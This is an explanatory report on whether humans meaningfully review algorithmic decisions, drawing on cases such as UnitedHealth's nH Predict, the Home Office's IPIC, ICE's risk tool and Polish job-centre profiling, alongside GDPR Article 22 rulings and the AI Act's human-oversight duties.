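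One of the patients they describe, Dolores Millam, broke her leg in the summer of 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000. Her first two appeals failed, but a judge then ruled that the insurer should pay in full. A doctor's order like hers is the kind of fact that should lead a person to depart from a forecast, though a case that reporters chose can't show how often the forecasts were wrong.

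According to an Ars Technica report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, documents STAT obtained show that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

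STAT's summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target. For a single 16-day stay, 1% is less than four hours. If the target instead applies to a case manager's whole caseload of, say, thirty patients with an average forecast of 16 days, the forecasts total 480 days and the manager may go over by about five days in total. Approving an extra week for one patient would exceed that unless another patient left early.

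Even a manager who made perfect decisions would usually miss such a target. Suppose the manager has thirty patients and the forecasts are right on average, but the stay a patient needs typically differs from the forecast by eight days (the standard deviation). If every patient got exactly the time they needed, the total would land within 3% of the forecast about 26% of the time, and within 1% about 9% of the time. If totals below the forecast also counted as a success, the manager would meet the 1% target about 54% of the time. The caseload and the eight days are invented, but chance has a large effect on any small group of patients. A manager who met the target every month would probably be fitting patients' stays to the forecast.

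### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only". The company gave its fullest account in a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). By that account, about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still needs the care, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, known as medical directors. The company says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

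Coordinators use the forecasts to plan for a patient's return home and to help set the date of the next review, though the company says coordinators ultimately set that date using their own clinical judgement. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents to show that medical directors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

The company argued that performance measures for coordinators were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. But the alleged target would penalise coordinators for approving stays longer than the forecast, which would give them a reason to refer doubtful cases to a physician instead. Physicians could then make every denial, as UnitedHealth says, while the target influenced which patients reached them and when. The litigation could test this possibility, but nobody has yet established that it happened.

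Another case that Ross and Herman describe raises doubts about how separate the forecast and the physicians' decisions were. The algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer qualified. The case dates from 2019 and involved a different insurer. Citing the forecast doesn't prove that the decision depended on it, but it does show that the physician had seen the number before giving a supposedly independent judgement.

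### What the court has decided so far

Families of UnitedHealth members sued the company in November 2023. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to wrongfully end or refuse coverage. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reports that the families also say employees who deviate from the tool's projections are "disciplined and terminated, regardless of whether a patient requires more care". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit".

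In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected UnitedHealth's argument about coordinators and ordered the company to hand over documents on the coordinators' performance measures, pay and discipline, going back to November 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The families will also see documents on whether UnitedHealth designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code or data. These rulings establish only that the documents are relevant. The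 court will consider later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer adopted the contractor and the software together, this figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from the algorithm and how much from naviHealth's staff and rules.

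In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court's permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. By August 2026, the two sides were arguing about damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the families say that members overpaid for plans that promised human review, and they oppose UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence based on prices filed with regulators.

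The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The complaint says that patients won roughly 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody knows how appeals of the other 99,800 would have gone, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Appeals also review the denial rather than the accuracy of nH Predict's forecast.

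The low appeal rate may still affect how staff behave. If patients rarely appeal, a coordinator will seldom hear that a stay was too short, but a stay that runs long would immediately count against the target.

### Explaining only the rejections

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes it as an algorithm that identifies migrants and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group made freedom of information requests for a year before it received documents about the tool.

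According to EIN, an immigration law site that cites the Guardian's report on these documents, officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, but "no explanation is required" to accept one. The procurement manager in the earlier example could likewise approve firm K with one click but had to justify choosing M.

The Home Office gave its own account of IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. The ICO quotes that account in its decision *Home Office* (2024). The tool uses prewritten rules that include or exclude certain conditions to suggest the next action on a case, and it lists the results in order of priority. The Home Office says that IPIC "provides recommendations only", isn't trained on data and does no profiling. It also says that a member of staff accepts or rejects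 each recommendation, with no targets for either.

Having no targets is an important difference from what STAT reported about naviHealth. But extra work can discourage rejections without any target. Let q be the chance, in the official's own view, that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose that rejecting a wrong recommendation is worth b to the official, rejecting a right one costs d, and the paperwork for a rejection costs c in extra effort. Rejecting is worthwhile for the official only if

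q·b − (1 − q)·d > c, which is the same as q > (c + d)/(b + d).

If b and d are both 10 and the paperwork is no burden, the official rejects any recommendation more likely to be wrong than right. If the burden is 3, the threshold rises from 50% to 65%, so the official approves some recommendations that they believe are probably wrong. An official who is tired, or who gets no thanks for catching mistakes, may value b and d at only 4, which raises the threshold to 87.5%. Once the burden is as large as b, the official never gains by rejecting a recommendation, even when the error is obvious.

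The official's effort is also small compared with what is at stake for the migrant, who has no say in whether the official makes that effort.

Making one choice take more effort than the other can be reasonable when one kind of mistake is much worse. Allegheny County's rule that supervisors must justify not investigating a high-risk report is an example, because a child may die if abuse is missed. The Home Office would need a similar argument for making enforcement the easier choice. Rejecting a recommendation needlessly may delay a case, but accepting one carelessly could start action against someone who has a right to stay.

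The documents show what officials are asked to do when they use the tool, but not what they do in practice. Measuring the tool's effect would require data on the share of recommendations officials reject, how long they spend on each, and what happens to the cases afterwards. Outsiders also can't fully examine the tool's rules, because in November 2024 the ICO decided that the Home Office could withhold parts of them under an exemption that protects the operation of immigration controls. The decision covered only access to information, not whether the human review is adequate.

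Privacy International put that question to the same regulator on 18 August 2025. Privacy International (2025) says that migrants "appear to be subject to automated decision making without adequate human review" and aren't told enough to challenge it. According to Computer Weekly, the 94-page complaint also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring, and follows the group's successful complaint about the GPS tagging of asylum seekers. These are still a campaign group's allegations, and the Home Office says that staff make the decisions.

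### When the software stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain the people it arrests while their immigration cases continue. Since 2012, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has advised its officers, supposedly by estimating whether a person would abscond or endanger the public. Evans and Koulish were the first researchers to get access to the algorithm. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), they argue that political preferences shaped its recommendations more than risk did.

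On 5 June 2017, ICE stopped the program from recommending release. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) used the suddenness of this change to measure its effect.

| | Before 5 June 2017 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Could recommend detention | Yes | Yes |
| Could recommend release | Yes | No |
| Could refer the case to a supervisor | Yes | Yes, but did so two-thirds less often |
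| Officers could still order release | Yes | Yes, against the recommendation |
| Share of decisions that were releases | About 10% | About 5% |

Sources conflict on whether the program could also recommend release on bond. A court declaration by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) lists setting a bond among the program's possible recommendations. The Intercept (2020) reports that ICE removed this option in 2015. But in 2018 the agency said the program could still advise on whether someone was eligible for bond, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*.

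When Reuters asked about the main change, an ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the release recommendation and noted that staff could override the program. Above the Law's *ICE rigged its vetting tool to make sure it can always keep* (2018) quotes the Reuters report.

Hausman reports that after the change, the program recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before, not nearly enough to replace the releases the program used to recommend. Releases fell by half, but an auditor who looked only at how often officers followed advice to detain would have seen almost no change.

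Hausman also found that when officers ordered a release against the recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

The officers knew that release was possible, unlike the procurement manager, who never saw the firms that the filter removed. But removing the option changed who had to defend a release. Like the bail judges described earlier, an officer who follows advice to release someone has some protection from blame. If the officer releases someone without that advice, the release is an exception, and the officer may have to answer for it alone, with less independence than a judge has.

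The missing option may not have caused the whole fall. ICE reduced referrals to supervisors at the same time, so Hausman's estimate covers both changes. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of cases from 2013 to 2019, found that officers started departing from the program's recommendations in February 2017, just after President Trump took office. The researchers conclude that the June change formalised a no-release policy that officers had already begun to apply. The sharp drop in June suggests that the software change still made a difference, but it was part of a wider policy.

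Hausman's comparison is more informative than the detention counts in some press reports because it measures the share of decisions that ended in release. The counts make the effect look larger. Vice, for example, links the software change to a more than threefold rise in detentions in 2017, to over 43,000. But detentions also rise when an agency arrests more people, and the program could still recommend release for the first five months of that year.

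### The New York lawsuit

The NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE's New York office in 2020 over what they called a no-release policy. Davis Vanguard reports that the share of people granted release there fell from 47% before June 2017 to 4% over the next two years. The 47% probably covers only people the program rated low risk, because The Intercept reports that the program had recommended detention without bond for 53% of that group between 2013 and 2017, leaving 47%.

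A federal judge ruled against the agency in 2020 and ordered it to rescind the policy. The organisations that brought the case later accused ICE of defying the court's orders (ACLU, *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*). In March 2025, their lawyers told the court that the practice had returned. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), they said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. That figure comes from one side in the case, but if it is right, restoring the "release" option in the software might achieve little in an office whose managers don't want officers to choose it.

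### Why clerks in Poland changed so few results

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk at the job centre entered a person's answers to a set of questions, and an algorithm used them to assign a profile, which determined what help the person could get. According to HIIG, a German research institute, 2% of people received profile I, 65% profile II and 33% profile III. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that people in profile III couldn't appeal and lost access to most employment programmes.

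Clerks could change the result but reportedly did so in only about 0.58% of cases. Whether they were approving whatever the computer produced depends on how many of the profiles were wrong, which the override rate doesn't measure. The table assumes, generously, that every change was correct.

| Share of profiles that were wrong | Largest share of errors that clerks can have corrected |
|---|---|
| 0.58% | 100% |
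| 1% | 58% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 3% |

The clerks may have caught most of the algorithm's mistakes if it made few, but they missed nearly all of them if it misjudged one person in five.

There are other explanations besides accuracy. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category, so clerks may have seen errors and been unable to act on them. They may also have been too busy to check, or have known too little about the algorithm to question it. Some may have obtained a different profile without recording an override, by changing the answer to the question about the main obstacle to returning to work, which had 22 fixed options. The loan officers who manipulated data to get the decisions they wanted did something similar.

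AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. This makes it less likely that clerks changed so few results because they were satisfied. But a profile can be accurate and still useless to a clerk who has no suitable training course to offer.

The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly arguing that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use. The government later decided to scrap it. A clerk who followed the software exactly may not always have followed the law. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the algorithm and the legislation to decisions made behind the scenes during the algorithm's development.

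To find out whether extra paperwork is holding down its override rate, an organisation could drop it for a random half of its cases for a month. If the override rate in those cases stays at 0.6%, paperwork wasn't the main obstacle. If it rises to 5%, many people had been approving results they doubted, and the organisation can check a sample of the additional overrides to see whether they were right. Recording some clerks' views before they see the result, as suggested earlier, would also reveal disagreements that never become overrides.

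### Why an override should take some effort

Poland adopted profiling partly because of problems with human discretion. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, critics of the previous system said it was opaque, treated people differently from region to region, and let clerks favour more skilled applicants. Choosing people who will probably find work anyway, known as creaming, makes a job centre's results look good but leaves those who most need help without it. These problems can return if clerks can override an algorithm with one click and no explanation.

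Insurers had a comparable reason to question long stays. Ross and Herman write that for decades some nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that was unnecessary or never delivered. A forecast gives the insurer a reason to ask why a particular patient needs a longer stay. Asking can protect patients as well as save money, since many experts think these patients are often better served at home.

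Overrides also do not always favour the person whose case is being decided. When ICE officers began to depart from the program's advice in February 2017, releases fell. If officers had needed to name a fact about the person that the program had missed in order to override it, supervisors and courts would have had a record of the new practice months before the software changed. Many of the overrides by retail managers also turned out to be mistakes, though the managers had no bad motive.

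However, requiring more effort to override can prevent good overrides as well as bad ones. Suppose correcting an error gains the company 10 points and rejecting a good recommendation loses it 10. Two managers each believe that a recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong, so each expects overriding to gain the company 2 points on average. The first manager is right. The second is overconfident, and the true chance of an error is 40%, so overriding would lose 2 points on average. If both managers weigh gains and losses as the company does and consider the paperwork a 3-point loss, neither will override. The company avoids the second manager's expected loss but gives up an equal expected gain from the first.

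Requiring a written reason can work better than just making overrides take more effort, because an overconfident manager may have nothing specific to write, or may cite a fact that the software already used. This works only if someone reads the reasons and lets an override stand when the reason is good. A length-of-stay target doesn't meet these conditions, since a day over the forecast counts the same whether the coordinator was careless or right. A form that supervisors use mainly to find out who disagrees wouldn't meet them either.

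In Millam's case, a coordinator could have written "doctor has ordered no weight on the leg for six weeks" in less than a minute. A reviewer would then have known why 15 days was too short, and the insurer could have left the extra days out of any measure of the coordinator's performance.

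## Court rulings on when a human has really decided

In the EU, whether a human really made a decision affects the legal rights of the people subject to it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, splits this rule into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. When all three conditions hold, the regulation forbids the decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit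 consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

The word "solely" makes the quality of human involvement a legal question. The ban doesn't apply if a human really takes part, so companies have a reason to add a person to the process, and courts have to decide whether that person made any difference. European regulators' guidelines, which Metikoš (2023) discusses in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, require that the reviewer's role be more than symbolic and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

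Article 22 protects the borrower, job applicant or driver, so a manager with too little time or information to disagree with a recommendation can't use it to demand more. It also covers only decisions about people, so it may apply to a recruiter's shortlist but doesn't apply to a choice between two pump-housing companies. Managers may still benefit indirectly, because a company that has to prove its staff make the decisions has a reason to let them do so.

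Lawyers once expected little from the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a commentary first published in 2019, calls the ban's predecessor a "dead letter" and notes that systems that only support human judgement seem to escape the ban. Courts have since applied the ban to companies that said humans made the decisions.

### Uber's two reviewers

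On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. TaxiPoint reports that one case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which covers the first ruling in the case, the two had to agree before Uber closed an account.

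Review by two people could be a strong safeguard. If each reviewer independently caught half of the false alarms, only a quarter would get past both. If both approved whatever the software flagged, every false alarm would get through, even though the written procedure would be the same.

The lower court had not accepted that Uber acted without human input, but the appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's Kraków team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. Uber had therefore not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act".

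The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. The court considered the interview enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The court found only that Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers did in the other three cases. It didn't find that they had approved those cases unread, and they may or may not have used their own judgement. The interview is also imperfect evidence that a human really decided. A reviewer can learn something from it that the software lacks, such as a road closure that explains an odd route. But a company could interview every driver and still close every account, while a reviewer who spent an hour checking trip records without phoning anyone might have decided more independently.

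The other two cases were about access to information. Six drivers asked Uber how it matched them with passengers and set prices. Three drivers asked Ola about its fraud probability score, its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of trips. In 2021 a lower court had already ordered Ola to explain a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this order as a first for a Dutch court. The automated decision was a deduction from drivers' earnings, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

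The appeal court granted most of the requests. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and, at an aggregate level, the weight of each. Both companies had argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the court held that secrecy didn't justify withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a later penalty of €584,000 against Uber for failing to comply.

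However, the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and points out that Austria's regulator had granted a request for an explanation in such a case in 2020. Under the court's narrower reading, the fourth Uber driver lost both the protection of Article 22 and the claim to an explanation of the algorithm because of one interview.

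### When the score is the decision

The judges who ruled on Uber examined what the reviewers had done. The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

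The CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. No human calculates the score, so the second condition was easily met.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Under the ruling, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law provides one, and that court had serious doubts.

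A bank manager who nearly always follows the score therefore doesn't take it outside Article 22 by approving the refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* goes a little further and interprets the ruling to mean that humans at the bank didn't matter if they followed almost every score. But the judgment doesn't examine what the bank's staff did or decide whether the bank's own refusal was also an automated decision.

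The Court gave no percentage for "almost all", and the overall rate at which a bank follows the score could mislead it. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications. It refuses 196 of the 200 with a low score. It approves 600 of the 800 with a good score and refuses the rest for other reasons. The bank has followed the score in 796 cases, or about 80%, which looks like independent judgement. But it refused 98% of the applicants with low scores, which is the figure that matters to them.

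It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a company that uses its own software. The judges were worried about a gap that arose because one firm calculated the score and another used it. A company that does both can't say that another firm has the explanation. Still, the Court defined "decision" broadly enough that an internal score might count. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after this ruling, even a system that meets the AI Act's requirements for human oversight may produce an automated decision under Article 22.

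### What explanation a person is owed

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't explain the refusal.

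An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had produced by the same method over a year, so that the woman could check its answer.

The CJEU instead ruled that the person is entitled to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used, however complex the system is. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

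For example, the operator might tell a customer that it would have accepted them with two fewer late payments. This is more useful to most people than a formula because they can compare it with their bills. But it could be true and still omit something the customer might care about more, such as the score also depending heavily on their address. If the company complies with its duty to explain which data it used, the customer should learn this.

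The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company can still claim secrecy, but it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

### Newer cases and the proposal to change the rule

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several later decisions. In September 2025 Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. That November, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

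The largest penalty also came that month, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low ratings. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disagrees and is appealing. A spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said that Uber's policies include human reviews.

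The regulator found no human involvement at all, so the fine doesn't establish how much is enough. The regulator's deputy chair said a human should have "looked at" the decisions first, but the Amsterdam court had already required more than that. According to PPC Land, the regulator's 2025 draft guidance also sets a stricter standard, under which reviewers should have real authority to overrule the algorithm and use that authority when appropriate.

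A pending Dutch lawsuit could test a harder situation. The foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating trips automatically. No court has accepted this claim yet. If one did, Uber couldn't easily comply by adding human reviewers, because passengers won't wait while a person chooses a driver.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. It would also state that a company can use software alone even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes this as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar objection.

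The EU's member states may not agree to the change. In the Council of the EU, where they discuss the proposal, a compromise text dated 20 February 2026 appears to drop the new structure for Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The reform was still pending in August. If the Commission's version became law, more companies could openly let software decide, and fewer would need to prove that a person had made the decision.

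### Proving that somebody decided

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, it is almost impossible to prove from the outside that a human made a decision. That may be true of a single approval with no record. Over many cases, a company can collect better evidence than Uber offered in Amsterdam, though each kind of evidence has a weakness.

| Evidence | What it supports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
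| A written review procedure | Staff have instructions to look beyond the software | They may not follow it |
| Reviewers' powers and training | They could have changed the result | They may never do so |
| A conversation with the person | The reviewer could learn new facts | It may be a formality |
| A log of the files opened | The reviewer had the evidence | Opening a file isn't reading it |
| Past reversals, with reasons | Reviews sometimes change the result | An accurate system leaves few errors to reverse |
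| The reviewer's view before seeing the recommendation | The reviewer reached a conclusion alone | Usually available only for a sample |
| Invented cases with a wrong recommendation | Reviewers notice errors | They may take more care if they suspect a test |

The weakness of counting reversals matters most for a manager who reviews recommendations carefully and agrees with them. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time, and a manager catches 80% of its errors without rejecting any correct recommendations. The manager will reverse about 8 recommendations in 1,000. Over 200 cases, one in five such managers would reverse none and so have the same record as someone who approved everything unread.

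*Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) raises the broader problem that meaningful human input becomes very difficult if a company expects its system to outperform people. The law might then have to treat every such system as solely automated. That seems too strong, since the loan evaluators described earlier improved on a very accurate algorithm. A manager who examines the evidence and reaches the same conclusion as the software can also make a real decision, even without improving accuracy.

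A court that relied on reversal counts could also make companies' decisions worse. A company could tell its reviewers to reverse 3% of recommendations, and the reviewers could meet the target by choosing cases at random.

Testing reviewers with invented cases gives better evidence. If they get 40 made-up files in which the software wrongly accuses a driver of fraud and reject 30 of the accusations, they clearly aren't approving everything. This still shows only how the team usually works. A driver in court wants to know whether somebody considered their particular case. To show that, the company needs a note from the time of the decision, ideally naming something the reviewer checked that the software hadn't supplied.

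A form like the Home Office's, which requires reasons only when staff reject a recommendation, leaves no record of why they accepted one. People usually go to court over recommendations that staff accepted, such as closing their account or refusing them a loan, so the organisation will have its best evidence of human judgement in the cases least likely to be challenged.

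## What EU, UK and Californian law requires of human oversight

Under Article 22, courts ask after the event whether a person really made the decision. Several newer laws set out in advance what a person overseeing a system must be able to know and do. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose strictest requirements apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk.

The Act divides those duties between the provider and the deployer. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. An employer that buys a recruitment tool is usually a deployer.

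### Which decisions count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, gives eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the justice system and democratic processes.

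The Act names particular tasks within those areas. In employment, they include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and helping to decide who is promoted or dismissed. In essential services, they include scoring a person's creditworthiness. The Act would therefore probably cover the hiring test and the consumer loans described earlier if they took place in the EU. It would not cover choosing a supplier of pump housings or marking down coats, and most likely would not cover setting school start times. Managers who make those decisions get very little from the Act, even if their screens show them almost no information.

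A company can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a person to approve the results. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's class doesn't depend on whether a person takes part in the decision. Article 22, by contrast, doesn't apply to a decision with real human involvement.

A narrower exception covers Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they only do preparatory work. Software that sorts applications by language might qualify. The exception never covers systems that profile people, such as software that ranks applicants on their personal characteristics. A provider that relies on the exception must still document its reasoning and register the system.

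### A postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. As of December 2026, no employer has to comply with the Act's rules on human oversight, logs or competent overseers yet.

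Many systems already on the market will be exempt for longer, because the duties will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the new date. According to the regulation's preamble, this exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. A company could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 without these rules applying, provided that the vendor first sold the tool in the EU before December 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

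The official reason for the delay is that national authorities and technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

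One of the unfinished standards covers human oversight. Public comments on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards institute. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that market AI systems or put them into service. A separate draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May.

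Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same complaint, since the postponement does not change the wording of the oversight duty.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the purchasing software, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could, but now they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

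### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to an invented tool that ranks job applicants.

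| Item | The overseer must be able to | For a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Learn that it handles career breaks badly, and notice if it starts rejecting everyone from one college |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept a ranking unchecked |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of success or a place in the top fifth |
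| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview the applicant ranked thirtieth |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt automatic rejection emails while someone checks a fault |

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

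Item (b) is the weakest of the five, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. A provider might try to comply by adding a sentence to the manual. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it, and that the duty of awareness will be hard to enforce. The meal experiment described earlier reduced over-reliance by changing when people saw the answer, but Article 14 doesn't require providers to try anything like that.

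Item (d) gives the overseer a clear power but doesn't address the burdens or risks of using it. The American immigration officers could override their software after it stopped recommending release, but few did. The item also doesn't mention forms that only dissenters must fill in, or targets for agreeing with the software. A lawyer could argue that a person who risks dismissal for overriding isn't really "enabled" to do it. No court has ruled on this, since the duty doesn't apply yet.

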